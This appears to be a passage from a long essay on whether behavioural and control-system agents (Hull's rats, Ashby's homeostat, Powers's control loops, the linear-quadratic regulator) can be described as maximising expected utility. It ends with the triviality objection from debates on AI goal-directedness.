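The product still falls to zero when the drive does, which makes it hard to explain a well-fed rat crossing an electrified floor. Kenneth Spence, Hull's former student, added drive and incentive instead of multiplying them, giving E = (D + K) × H, so an animal with no drive can still act if the incentive is good enough. Spence also stopped treating drive reduction as the condition for learning a habit of this kind. His equation fits more of the evidence than Hull's, but only because it gives up the claim that made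 Hull's a theory of drive reduction.

### From push to pull

Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, dates the dominance of drive theories from about 1900 to the 1970s. He thinks the most compelling evidence against them came from 1960s brain-stimulation studies of hunger and reward. Incentive theories largely replaced drive theories. In incentive theories, an animal moves because food or a cue for food attracts it, and the state of its body changes how strongly. An earlier review, *Motivation concepts in behavioral neuroscience* (2004), lists drive reduction among many concepts, including incentive motivation and the difference between "liking" a reward and "wanting" it.

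Need still matters in an incentive theory. In one experiment that Berridge describes, people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them and then could pour themselves a fruit drink. Happy faces made them pour more, drink more and offer more money for it, and angry faces had the opposite effect, although their reported mood did not change. This happened only in people who were already thirsty. Hull was apparently right that motivation can work without a change in feeling and that bodily state multiplies the effect of other things, but he was wrong to treat relief as the only kind of reward.

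Berridge's own work again separates valuing something from being moved by it, as Locke did. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, still licked their lips normally at a sweet taste but no longer tried to eat. The reverse can happen in addiction, where people may want a drug intensely while liking it less than before, as may be true of the drunkard in Locke's *Of Power*.

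Drive reduction still has some support. When experimenters switch on certain hunger neurons in mice, the mice eat, and they may later avoid a flavour that accompanied the stimulation, as if the hunger had been unpleasant. Yet in other experiments mice worked to turn the same neurons on. Mice worked to turn off stimulation of thirst neurons, as Hull would have expected, though Berridge suspects that gentler stimulation might give a different result. Hunger and thirst can be miserable, but it is unclear how much of ordinary eating and drinking that misery explains.

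### What kind of agent the rat is

Even if Hull's theory is flawed as an account of real rats, it describes a definite agent, so we can ask whether that agent's choices have a utility representation. The final equation suggests they might. It has a term for the amount of reward, with diminishing returns, and a term for delay that reduces the reaction potential as a discount factor would, but it has no term for probability.

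The omission matters in a choice between two levers. Lever A always delivers a pellet and lever B delivers one half the time. The rat presses A 20 times and B 100 times, which gives 20 reinforcements on A and 50 on B. With the same learning rate as before, the habits are 0.75 and 0.97, and at a drive of 60 the reaction potentials are 45 and 58. The 50 failures on B also leave some inhibition, but much of it wears off if the experimenter spaces the presses well apart. Unless the remaining inhibition is more than 13 points, the rat prefers B, even though B delivers a pellet half as often. If the numbers of presses were swapped, the rat would prefer A by a wide margin.

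No fixed utilities for "pellet" and "no pellet" produce both preferences. Mistaken beliefs about the odds are an unlikely explanation, because the rat has seen lever B fail fifty times and knows more about it than about the other lever. Calling reaction potential itself the utility would make it true only by definition that the rat maximises utility.

Hull's mechanism strengthens responses that relief has followed and multiplies their strength by the present drive, without comparing expected outcomes. An experiment can distinguish such an agent from one that looks ahead. After a rat has learned to press a lever for pellets, the experimenter makes it ill after it eats the same pellets somewhere else, then returns it to the lever with the pellet supply switched off. Hull's basic equation predicts that a hungry rat will press as before, because nothing has changed the habit. Christopher Adams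 and Anthony Dickinson ran this experiment around 1980, and their rats pressed less. But after very long training, rats in such experiments often went on pressing. Rats seem both to look ahead and to act from habit, and Hull described the habit, which takes over with practice. Reinforcement learning later repaired part of the theory by treating the fall in drive as a reward that the agent learns to predict.

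In Hull's theory, a rat's hunger can be satisfied, and after a meal the rat stays idle until some drive returns. Olds's experiments show that reward doesn't always satiate in this way. Olds reports that one rat with an electrode in its hypothalamus pressed a pedal for brain stimulation more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward did slow down. One of them pressed about 1,000 times when it had the pedal for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the pedal all day. Whether an animal becomes satiated seems to depend on which part of its reward system is active.

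The rat can also act without a final objective. Its drives evolved because animals that ignored their needs died, but the rat doesn't represent survival or aim at it. Locke thought the desire for happiness lay behind all our uneasinesses, but the rat has no such master drive behind its hunger, thirst and pain. It can't choose its setpoints, though experience can give it new drives. Miller's rats, for example, came to fear the white compartment where they had been shocked. A drive acquired this way may go on producing behaviour long after the shocks have stopped.

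## The thermostat, Ashby's homeostat and Powers's control loops

Hull kept purposes out of his equations. In 1943, the year his *Principles of Behavior* appeared, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed to bring purpose back into science by tying it to negative feedback. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build an anti-aircraft device that would predict where an enemy plane would be when the shell arrived. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that act to reduce the difference between the current state and a goal. Rosenblueth already knew many such systems from his work on how the body regulates itself.

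### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified behaviour by what an observer can see from outside the object. They defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. It is active if the object supplies the energy, and purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if the object's remaining distance from the goal controls what it does on the way. A torpedo that homes in on a ship has a purpose of its own, but a clock, though made for a purpose, has none of its own because its movement leads to no final condition.

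The thermostat has become the standard example, though it doesn't appear in the paper. It works like the cistern, but controls temperature instead of water level. If someone sets a bath's thermostat to 37°C and then warms the water to 40°C, we can predict that the temperature will stay between perhaps 36°C and 40°C from then on.

On this account, the present error causes the behaviour, so the goal does not have to act from the future. The account also suggested what the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, does. A machine that corrects itself too strongly overshoots, then overcorrects and swings ever more widely. Patients with damage to the cerebellum do much the same when they lift a glass of water. The hand shakes more and more as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues inferred that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful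 movement. The similarity between patient and machine is good evidence that people use feedback to carry out their purposes, but it doesn't follow that having a purpose consists in using feedback.

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definitions were far too broad. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that a motionless object among moving ones would count as behaving. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, reports two more troublesome cases. The 1943 paper gives a roulette wheel as an example of a machine built for purposelessness, but a wheel with a weight fixed to it will keep stopping at the same place, which looks like a final condition. And a clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve reaches a definite correlation in time with another event. Taylor also raised the problem of absent goals. If a man hunts for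 a pin in a room that doesn't contain one, no signal from the goal can be guiding him.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They accepted the weighted wheel and added passive purposeful behaviour, such as the swing of a compass needle, to their classification. They insisted that we must be able to recognise a purpose from the act, without studying or speculating about the structure of whatever performs it. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener ask what important difference it makes to our analysis whether a person or a set of sensors and controls is steering.

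The reply is consistent, but it is a large concession, because it implies that a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl has a purpose too. Rosenblueth and Wiener could have answered the case of the clock better by pointing out that a torpedo knocked off course turns back towards the ship, whereas the hands of the stopped clock stay at ten past twelve if someone moves them there. The weighted wheel does return after a push, so we can exclude it only by looking inside. Like the balance in Leibniz's clock, it has nothing that senses a deviation, but they couldn't say so because of the rule about structure. The missing pin is less of a problem if we put the goal inside the agent. A thermostat in a freezing house with a broken boiler still has a setpoint of 20°C, though nothing in the house is at that temperature.

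Taylor thought purpose requires something like desire and belief, and a thermostat has at most a very limited form of either. It regulates one variable with a couple of actions and never chooses between gambles, so the axioms of expected utility have little to apply to.

### A machine that rewires itself

A thermostat works only if somebody has connected it the right way round. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, wanted to know how an animal gets its connections right when nobody has set them. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) gives the example of a kitten meeting a fire for the first time. It may walk almost into the fire, spit at it or stalk it. Later it sits at a distance where the fire warms it neither too much nor too little.

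Ashby began by defining survival as keeping what he called the essential variables, such as blood pressure, pulse and body temperature, within their limits. A man can cut his hair from four inches to one without harm, but if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 to 30 millimetres of mercury, he will soon die. Ashby thought an animal's variables could be ranked only roughly by importance, but his argument doesn't depend on the exact order.

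He then built a machine, the homeostat, in which the angles of four magnets are the variables to keep within limits. Each of its four units has a pivoted magnet and sends out a current in proportion to how far that magnet has turned from the centre. The current flows to coils in the other three units and turns their magnets. Each coil has one control that sets the direction of the incoming current and another that sets how much of it gets through. With some settings, the magnets settle at the centre and return there after a push, but with others a small push grows as it travels round the circuit and the magnets swing away faster and faster.

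So far this is ordinary feedback, which may or may not keep the magnets near the centre. Ashby added a second, slower kind. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and a switch in that unit steps to its next position, which changes the unit's connections. Each switch has 25 positions, with values that Ashby took from a published table of random numbers, so the four switches together allow 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. A switch keeps stepping until its magnet comes back within range, and the machine then keeps the connections it has.

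In one test Ashby used a single unit that fed back into itself. He reversed a connection by hand, which made the unit unstable. The magnet moved away from its central position, the switch stepped once, and the new setting happened to work. Then he reversed the connection again, and three settings failed before the fourth brought the magnet back. The second reversal had restored the original wiring, so the setting from the start of the test would have worked, but the machine keeps no record of which settings have worked before.

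The homeostat can also cope with changes its designer never considered. After it was finished, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they had to move together. This made the machine unstable, and it stepped through its settings until it found some that were stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, those settings no longer worked. Ashby gives the example of an automatic pilot connected to an aeroplane's ailerons the wrong way round. An ordinary automatic pilot would keep increasing every roll. A homeostat would do the same until the roll became large enough to trigger its switches, and would then change its connections until it found some that levelled the plane. Ashby writes that one could "safely" connect such a pilot at random, which seems optimistic, since the plane could crash before the homeostat found the right connections.

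In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby says the switching part of the machine "vetoes" every resting state of the magnets except those near the centre. The homeostat therefore keeps the first setting it finds that returns the magnets to the centre, even if that setting takes ten seconds, with a good deal of wobbling, and another would take one. The economist Herbert Simon later used the word "satisficing" for taking the first option that is good enough.

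Suppose we assign a utility of 1 to having all the homeostat's magnets within range and 0 to anything else. If one setting would keep the magnets in range against 99 disturbances out of 100 and another against only 60, an agent that maximised this utility would pick the first. The homeostat keeps whichever setting it finds first until a disturbance pushes the magnets out of range. Over a long run, though, its behaviour looks more like maximising, because it keeps the better setting for 100 disturbances on average and the other for only two and a half. If it lands on the two equally often, it spends about 98 per cent of its time in the better one, without ever comparing them. Ashby likened the process to natural selection.

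Blind search becomes very slow as the machine grows. If each of ten parts has an even chance of being right, and all ten must be right at once, the search takes about a thousand tries on average. With a hundred parts it takes about 10³⁰. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle simulated the machine inside a robot and also found that it took longer with more units. Ashby knew about this problem and spent the later chapters of his book on systems whose parts can adapt separately, so that one part's success isn't lost when another fails.

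The homeostat's only final objective is to keep its four magnets within the ranges that its builder set. One magnet's position can't compensate for another's, so a setting lasts only if all four magnets stay in range. If no setting achieved this, the switches would keep stepping forever.

### What a good regulator has to model

Nothing in the homeostat represents the world around it, unless its current connections count as a representation. Late in Ashby's life, he and the engineer Roger Conant claimed to have proved that successful regulation requires a model, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). They concluded that, so far as a brain regulates its owner's survival successfully and efficiently, it must learn by forming models of its environment. Their short proof establishes much less than the title states.

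An unregulated greenhouse might be at 5°C in cold weather, 20°C in mild weather and 35°C in hot weather. Its regulator can open the vents, which lowers the temperature by 15 degrees, switch on one or two heaters, which add 15 degrees each, or do nothing. Conant and Ashby judge a regulator's success by how low the entropy of the outcomes is. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. A regulator that uses one heater in cold weather, does nothing in mild weather and opens the vents in hot weather always keeps the greenhouse at 20°C, so it is optimal.

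Suppose that in mild weather a regulator sometimes does nothing and sometimes switches on a heater, so that the outcome is sometimes 20°C and sometimes 35°C. Moving a little probability from the less common outcome to the more common one would make the outcomes less spread out, so the regulator is not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state of the system must therefore have the same result. If there is more than one such action, we can keep one and drop the others without changing any outcome. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a rule that assigns a single action to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system because its actions mirror the system's states in this way.

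Conant and Ashby admit that some regulators do just as well without being models, but they call these unnecessarily complex. An example would be a regulator that tosses a coin to choose between a gas heater and an identical electric one. The theorem also doesn't require the regulator to predict anything. A card on the greenhouse wall reading "heater if cold, vents if hot" is enough, and if one action worked in all weather, the rule wouldn't need to depend on the weather. Entropy is lowest when the temperature is constant, whatever its value. Two heaters in cold weather, one in mild weather and none in hot weather would keep the greenhouse at a steady 35°C, which has the same entropy as a steady 20°C. To favor 20°C, the regulator would need a setpoint, which the theorem doesn't supply.

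Conant and Ashby consider thermostats poor regulators because a device that responds only to errors must wait for one, so it can never remove all variation from the outcome. They contrast it with a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. The temperature of the cow's brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body produces heat in advance. The brain centre that reacts to a fall in blood temperature is only a reserve.

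Researchers in artificial life have built many simple agents that perform their tasks with no apparent internal model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, present a new theorem that accommodates such agents. They define a good set of acceptable combined states of agent and environment. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains some group of states that the pair never leaves once in it. They prove that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates in response to sensory input.

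Suppose the good set is a room temperature of 19°C to 25°C, and a thermostat heats whenever its latest reading is below 22°C. An observer can read "heater on" as the belief that the room is between 19°C and 22°C, and "heater off" as the belief that it is between 22°C and 25°C. Each new reading changes the heater's state in a way that fits this interpretation. Some agents will have only a trivial belief, such as that the room is somewhere in the acceptable range, and this is how Virgo and colleagues explain agents that seem to have no model.

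*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) adopts this version because it covers agents that sense only part of their surroundings, whereas the original assumed perfect knowledge of the system's state. But the beliefs now depend on the observer, who also chooses the good set. Two observers may therefore attribute different goals and beliefs to the same machine, so Taylor was partly right. As with a utility representation, the description need not match anything inside the agent.

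### Powers's loops

William Powers, who had trained in physics, thought that psychologists had misunderstood feedback. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), he lists four blunders that had delayed the revolution cybernetics once seemed to promise in psychology. One was failing to describe control from the point of view of the behaving system. A thermostat senses only the temperature of its own sensor, not that of the room. If someone holds a lighted match under the sensor, the heating goes off and the room gets cold. In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), Powers argues that people and animals likewise act to keep their perceptions at the values they intend. He argued that a mechanism that does this has inner purposes in the full human sense.

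His basic loop compares a perception, p, with a reference, r, which is his name for a setpoint. The difference, r − p, is the error, and the output, o, is the error multiplied by a gain, G. The output acts on the world, where a disturbance, d, also acts, and the two together determine the perception:

o = G(r − p)

p = o + d

Suppose a person is using a handle to keep a spot of light on a mark, so that r is 0, and the gain is 50. A disturbance that the person cannot see then pushes the spot 51 millimetres to the right. The loop settles with the handle offsetting 50 millimetres of that push, which leaves the spot 1 millimetre to the right of the mark. An experimenter who could see only the spot and the hand would see a large hand movement and almost nothing that could have caused it, because the movement mirrors the hidden disturbance. For this reason, Yin argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*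 that the usual methods of psychology and neuroscience, which treat behaviour as the effect of earlier inputs, do not apply to systems with negative feedback.

A person sets a thermostat's reference by turning the dial, but in Powers's theory most references come from other loops. A higher loop's output sets the reference for a lower loop rather than moving a muscle directly. Gary Cziko introduces the theory in *The Things We Do* with a car's cruise control, which holds the speed the car was going when the driver pressed the button, say 65 miles an hour. The driver picked 65 because he promised to arrive by six, and if he runs late he will set 70. He keeps promises because he wants to be a reliable person. In 1973 Powers proposed nine levels, from the intensity of a sensation at the bottom to general principles and ideas of oneself at the top.

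References at the lower levels therefore change all the time, but the chain has to end somewhere, and Powers ended it with a small set of bodily variables whose references are inherited, much like Ashby's essential variables. When one of these variables stays far from its reference for long, the nervous system changes its own connections at random until the error falls. Powers called this reorganisation and took the idea largely from the homeostat. So even a person's highest aims are not quite final, because a lasting bodily error can disturb and replace them.

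Many descriptions fit any one action, so the theory needs a way to find out which perception a person is controlling. In Powers's test for the controlled variable, the experimenter guesses the variable, works out how much a disturbance would change it if nobody were controlling it, and applies the disturbance. If the variable changes much less than that, the experimenter checks that the person's own actions are opposing the disturbance and that control fails when the person can no longer perceive the variable. In one of Powers's demonstrations, the experimenter and the subject each hold one end of a pair of rubber bands knotted together. If the subject has secretly decided to keep the knot over a dot on the table, the subject meets each of the experimenter's pulls with an equal and opposite one, and the knot hardly moves.

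This test handles Taylor's examples better than the 1943 definition did. The stopped clock fails it because nothing opposes a push on the hands. The weighted wheel opposes a push but also fails, because it has no perception for an experimenter to block. A thermostat does have one, and it stops controlling the room's temperature when someone wraps its sensor in a blanket. The test is better for dropping the rule that we must recognise purpose from the act alone.

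The best quantitative evidence comes from tracking tasks. In 2017 Maximilian Parker and colleagues had 20 adults follow a target that moved unpredictably along a line. Each person did three blocks of 15 one-minute trials, with the last block a week after the others. The researchers fitted a control loop to each person's first block, including a value for the reference, and used it to simulate the later blocks. Simulations from a person's own loop matched that person's tracking better than simulations from other people's loops, even after a week. The fitted values were also stable, with reliability scores between 0.88 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect. So the loop describes something lasting about how an individual tracks. But tracking is the task that a control loop models most naturally, and the experiment doesn't show whether promises and principles work the same way.

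### Two loops in conflict

A person has many loops, and sometimes two of them require opposite actions. Suppose a hungry animal is in a warm burrow, with food ten metres away in the snow. Let x be the animal's distance from the burrow in metres. The hunger loop pushes it outwards with a strength of a(10 − x), and the warmth loop pushes it back with a strength of bx, where a and b are the gains. If both gains are 1, the pushes balance at five metres, where the animal is cold and can't reach the food. Multiplying both gains by ten raises each push from 5 to 50, but the animal stays where it is. Powers thought that much human misery has this form, with two systems working hard against each other and neither reaching its goal.

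If the hunger gain rises to 4 and the other gain stays the same, the animal moves out to eight metres. The ratio of the gains determines how the animal trades off food against warmth. The balance point always minimises a(10 − x)² + bx², so an economist could say that the animal is minimising this function. Engineers often work in the other direction, choosing a function to minimise and deriving the gains from it. The two loops have a common scale only because they act on the same muscles.

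That doesn't work if the animal must either go or stay and nothing adds the pushes up. We can write each outcome as a pair of errors, hunger first and then cold. Going out gives (0, 6), because the animal is fed but very cold, and staying in gives (6, 0). The hunger loop measures blood sugar and the warmth loop measures body temperature, and neither contains any information about how many degrees a meal is worth. If we say that the animal prefers an outcome only when it has a smaller error in at least one loop and no larger error in the other, then the animal prefers neither.

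We can test whether the animal is indifferent by improving one option slightly. Suppose the snow melts a little, so that going out now gives (0, 5), which is better than (0, 6) for warmth and no worse for hunger. If the animal had been indifferent before, it should now prefer going. But staying is still better for warmth and going is still better for hunger, so the animal still has no preference. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, which violates the first of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. No single utility function can represent them, because it would assign each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or in some order.

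The animal will still do something, perhaps following whichever loop is stronger at that moment. This can leave it worse off with no gain in return. Suppose it can have (0, 5), but the warmth loop takes over and swaps this for (6, 0). Then the hunger loop takes over, but the weather has changed and the animal can now swap (6, 0) only for (0, 6). It ends up as well fed as it would have been with (0, 5), but colder. A rule against accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up would prevent this, but the animal would have to remember its past options, which neither a thermostat nor a homeostat can do.

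In Powers's theory, a higher loop can end the conflict by changing one of the two references, for example by lowering the reference for body temperature for the next hour. To do this sensibly, it must perceive a quantity that depends on both food and warmth, such as the animal's general condition. That quantity then provides the common scale, and the preferences may become complete. If no loop perceives such a quantity, only reorganisation can resolve the conflict, and it does so by chance.

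### When one need comes first

A designer might avoid such conflicts by ranking the needs. If air ranks above food, for example, the agent considers food only when two options are equally good for its breathing. The agent can then compare every pair of options, and its preferences are transitive. They can also satisfy independence if the agent compares chances of suffocating first and expected meals second, but they violate the continuity axiom.

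Let A be breathing safely with a good meal, B breathing safely without one, and C suffocating. The agent prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires that B be as good as some gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If p is less than 1, the gamble carries some risk of suffocation, so the agent prefers B. If p is 1, the gamble is just A, so the agent prefers the gamble. The agent is not indifferent at any value of p, so its preferences can't be represented by a single number for each outcome. They can be represented by two numbers for each outcome if the agent always compares the first and uses the second only to break ties.

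Real animals don't behave like this, and a designer would probably want to relax the rule. An obvious way is to ignore small differences in oxygen. For example, the agent could decide by oxygen if the oxygen errors of two options differ by at least one unit, and by food otherwise.

| Option | Oxygen error | Food error |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 3 |
| Q | 0.8 | 2 |
| R | 1.6 | 1 |

The agent prefers Q to P, because they differ by only 0.8 in oxygen and Q is better for food. It prefers R to Q for the same reason. But P and R differ by 1.6 in oxygen, so oxygen takes priority and the agent prefers P to R. These preferences form a cycle, so the relaxed rule, unlike the strict one, is not transitive.

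A safer approach gives oxygen a fixed range, as Ashby did with his essential variables, and counts every level within it as equally good. That removes the circle, but if breathing still has strict priority, the agent will refuse any extra risk of leaving the range, however small, for any meal. Since every mouthful carries a slight risk of choking, the agent would eat only because starvation would eventually stop its breathing too, and only as much as it needed to prevent that. Strict priority thus makes breathing something very like a final objective, with food as a means to it.

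## The linear-quadratic regulator: a feedback rule that maximises expected utility

Engineers usually assign a penalty to each thing that matters and add up the penalties, rather than ranking needs strictly. The standard example is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which penalises both deviations of a system's state from zero and control effort. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes its task as driving the state to zero while balancing the two.

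Suppose a boat is x degrees off course. At each step an autopilot turns it by u degrees and a random gust turns it by w degrees, so the next deviation is

x′ = x + u + w

The gusts are independent of one another and average zero. The cost of each step is x² + u², so a deviation of ten degrees adds a hundred times as much to it as a deviation of one degree. The system is linear because the new deviation is a plain sum, and the cost is quadratic because it is a sum of squares.

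### Deriving the rule

If we ignore the gusts for now, we can work backwards from the end of the voyage. On the last step, turning takes effort and improves the heading too late to count, so the autopilot does nothing and incurs a penalty of x². One step earlier, the penalty is x² + u² for that step and (x + u)² for the last. The total is smallest when u = −x/2, which makes it 1.5x².

The same reasoning works for every earlier step. If the cost from the next step onwards is P times the square of the deviation, the autopilot should choose u to minimise

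u² + P(x + u)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives u = −P/(1 + P) × x. Putting this back into the total gives the value of P for one step earlier:

new P = 1 + P/(1 + P)

Engineers call this a Riccati equation. Starting from P = 1 on the last step and working backwards, it gives 3/2, then 8/5, then 21/13. Far from the end, P stops changing, so P = 1 + P/(1 + P), which simplifies to P² = P + 1. The positive solution is (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618, the golden ratio. The autopilot should then correct 1.618/2.618, or about 0.618, of the deviation.

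*Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem* (Byström, Lystad and Nyman, 2010) shows that the corrections in this case are ratios of Fibonacci numbers. Counting back from the end, the first four are 0, 1/2, 3/5 and 8/13. With ten steps left, the correction agrees with its limit to six decimal places.

If the boat starts ten degrees off course, the 0.618 rule leaves it 3.8 degrees off after one step and 1.5 after two, with a total penalty of 162. Correcting everything at once gives a penalty of 200, because the large first turn is heavily penalised. Correcting half the deviation each time gives 167, so a slightly wrong rule adds little to the total.

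The final rule, u = −0.618x, is simple negative feedback. To apply it, the autopilot needs a compass and a way to multiply by 0.618.

### Why the gusts make no difference

With gusts, the result of a turn is uncertain, so the autopilot has to choose between lotteries. If the utility of a voyage is minus its total cost, the best choice minimises expected cost. If the gusts have variance s², the average value of (x + u + w)² is (x + u)² + s². The turn doesn't affect s², so the best turn is the same as it was without gusts. DTU Compute's *Linear quadratic regulator* (2026) derives the general case, in which noise also adds only a constant to the expected future cost. Far from the end of the voyage, each gust unavoidably adds about 1.618s² to that cost.

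The feedback rule is therefore the policy that maximises expected utility, even when compared with policies that use the whole history of the voyage. On a voyage of fixed length, the optimal corrections shrink over the last few steps. On an endless voyage, the total cost is infinite under any rule, so Palan, McCauley and colleagues (2020), in *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*, minimise the average cost per step. Correcting 0.618 of the deviation at every step achieves this minimum.

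Engineers call this property certainty equivalence, because the best action under uncertainty is the one that would be best if every uncertain quantity were certain to equal its expected value. Todorov (2014) derives it for systems that change continuously in *LQG*, and van de Water and Willems (1981) give a general formulation in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*.

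The property also holds when the compass is faulty. Suppose that, given the autopilot's information, the boat is equally likely to be on course or four degrees to the right. The expected deviation is two degrees, so the autopilot turns the boat 1.24 degrees to the left. If the chance of being off course is only five per cent, it turns the boat 0.12 degrees. Locke's rule doesn't scale the response to the odds in this way.

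Certainty equivalence depends on squared penalties and on gusts that simply add to the heading. If there are rocks close on one side, a sensible helmsman keeps further from them in gusty weather, because a gust towards the rocks does far more harm than a gust away from them does good. If large turns had more erratic results than small ones, the best rule would correct less than 0.618 of the deviation. But when both conditions hold, an autopilot that steers the same way in calm and gusty weather may still be weighing risks properly.

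The autopilot only applies a stored feedback rule, which an engineer derived beforehand by solving the Riccati equation. It does not weigh options or represent gusts, costs or the rest of the voyage, yet its choices satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Its goal is satiable, since it does nothing when the boat is on course. Its fixed final objective, minimising total cost, appears only in the engineer's calculation.

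### Kalman's inverse problem

In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), the engineer Rudolf Kalman reversed the usual problem by starting with a control rule and looking for every cost that would make it optimal. He assumed that the system and the rule are linear and constant, that the controller can measure the state, that there is one control variable and that the cost is quadratic. According to *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018), the general aim is to "reverse engineer" the cost from observations of optimal behaviour, and the method has since found many applications.

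For the autopilot, the natural costs have the form qx² + ru², where q and r are weights that can't be negative. The earlier derivation now gives a correction of P/(P + r). If an autopilot corrects a share K of the deviation, with K between 0 and 1, we can work out the ratio of the weights:

q/r = K²/(1 − K)

An autopilot that corrects half the deviation at each step acts as if being a degree off course were half as bad as turning by a degree. If it corrects nine tenths, it acts as if being a degree off course were 8.1 times as bad as turning by a degree.

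An autopilot that corrects by 1.5 times the deviation overshoots every time but still settles on its course. If the boat starts 10 degrees to the right, it swings to 5 degrees left, then 2.5 right, then 1.25 left. By the standards of Ashby or Powers, this autopilot is a working controller.

Yet no pair of weights makes the rule optimal unless both are zero, in which case every rule is equally good. An autopilot that corrects half the deviation leaves the boat as far off course after each step as this rule does, only on the other side, with a third of the turning and so a ninth of the quadratic turning cost. The half rule is therefore better if turning has any weight. If only deviation has weight, correcting the whole deviation at once is better than either.

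The formula gives the same answer. When P is not negative and r is positive, P/(P + r) lies between 0 and 1. A correction of 1.5 would require P = −3r, which would make the total future cost negative. That is impossible because no step has a negative cost. Palan and colleagues give a version of this test for systems with many variables.

The overshooting here comes from acting in separate steps. An autopilot that steers continuously can turn the boat at a rate of k times the deviation, and any positive k is optimal for some pair of weights. *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems* discusses such differences between acting in steps and acting continuously. But even when acting continuously, a rule can work without being optimal. Suppose a deviation grows by itself at a rate equal to its size. Any k above 1 will bring it back to zero, but with natural costs the best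 rule that does so has a k of at least 2. A rule with k = 1.5 therefore works, and does so without overshooting, but isn't optimal.

### A utility for any behaviour

One way to rescue the overshooting autopilot is to allow more kinds of cost. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that every linear feedback rule is optimal for some quadratic cost if the cost may include a term that multiplies the deviation by the control. Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, proved that for any linear rule that brings the system to rest, such a cost exists that is positive whenever the deviation or the control is not zero. For the 1.5 rule, their method can give

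4.5x² + 4xu + u²

From ten degrees off course, the 1.5 rule now has a total cost of 100, and correcting the whole deviation at once has a cost of 150. We can rewrite this cost as (u + 2x)² + x²/2. It penalises the deviation, as before, but it also penalises turning back by anything other than twice the deviation. It is hard to think of a reason to include this second penalty except to make the 1.5 rule optimal.

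Zanon and Bemporad have a good reason for constructing such cost functions. An engineer may want to replace a well-tuned controller with a planner that also stays within limits, such as a maximum rudder angle. The engineer then needs a cost function that makes the planner copy the old controller whenever the limits allow. The cost function can do this whether or not it describes what the old controller was meant to achieve.

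An even simpler cost is (u + 1.5x)², which is zero whenever the autopilot follows its rule and positive otherwise. Zanon and Bemporad use costs of this form in a second proof, and they point out that such a cost can also be written for rules that fail. Suppose someone wires an autopilot backwards, so that it turns the boat away from its course by half the deviation at each step. The cost (u − 0.5x)² is always zero for this autopilot, even though the boat goes round in circles.

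The triviality objection is that any agent can be described as maximising expected utility, even without linear rules or quadratic costs. We can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent does exactly what it would in fact do at each moment, and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches. The AI researcher Rohin Shah used the objection to argue that a machine does not necessarily pursue goals just because it can be described as an expected-utility maximiser. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* says this argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between consistent preferences and goals.

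Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make the same point with a broken thermostat that always outputs 20°C. We can say that its goal is to set the temperature to 20°C, just as we can say that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. They also recall from earlier research on inferring rewards from behaviour that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. Setting both of the autopilot's weights to zero produces the same empty case.

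### Restricting the utility in advance

A utility function can still explain an agent's behaviour if we restrict the possible functions before we look at what the agent does, just as we had to fix the list of outcomes for the expected-utility theorem. If we allow only costs of the form qx² + ru², with at least one weight above zero, the claim that an autopilot maximises utility can be false. It is false for the 1.5 rule, which minimises none of these costs.

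We can also use a restricted utility to predict behaviour in new conditions. Suppose weed fouls the rudder, so that each turn has only half its usual effect. With equal weights, the best command is now −0.78x instead of −0.618x. An autopilot that maximises this utility and takes the weed into account will switch to the new rule. An autopilot that only stores the number 0.618 will keep using the old rule, and its quadratic loss will be about three per cent higher than necessary. We can't predict either response from the utility that rewards an agent for doing whatever it does, because we have to know the response before we can write that utility down.

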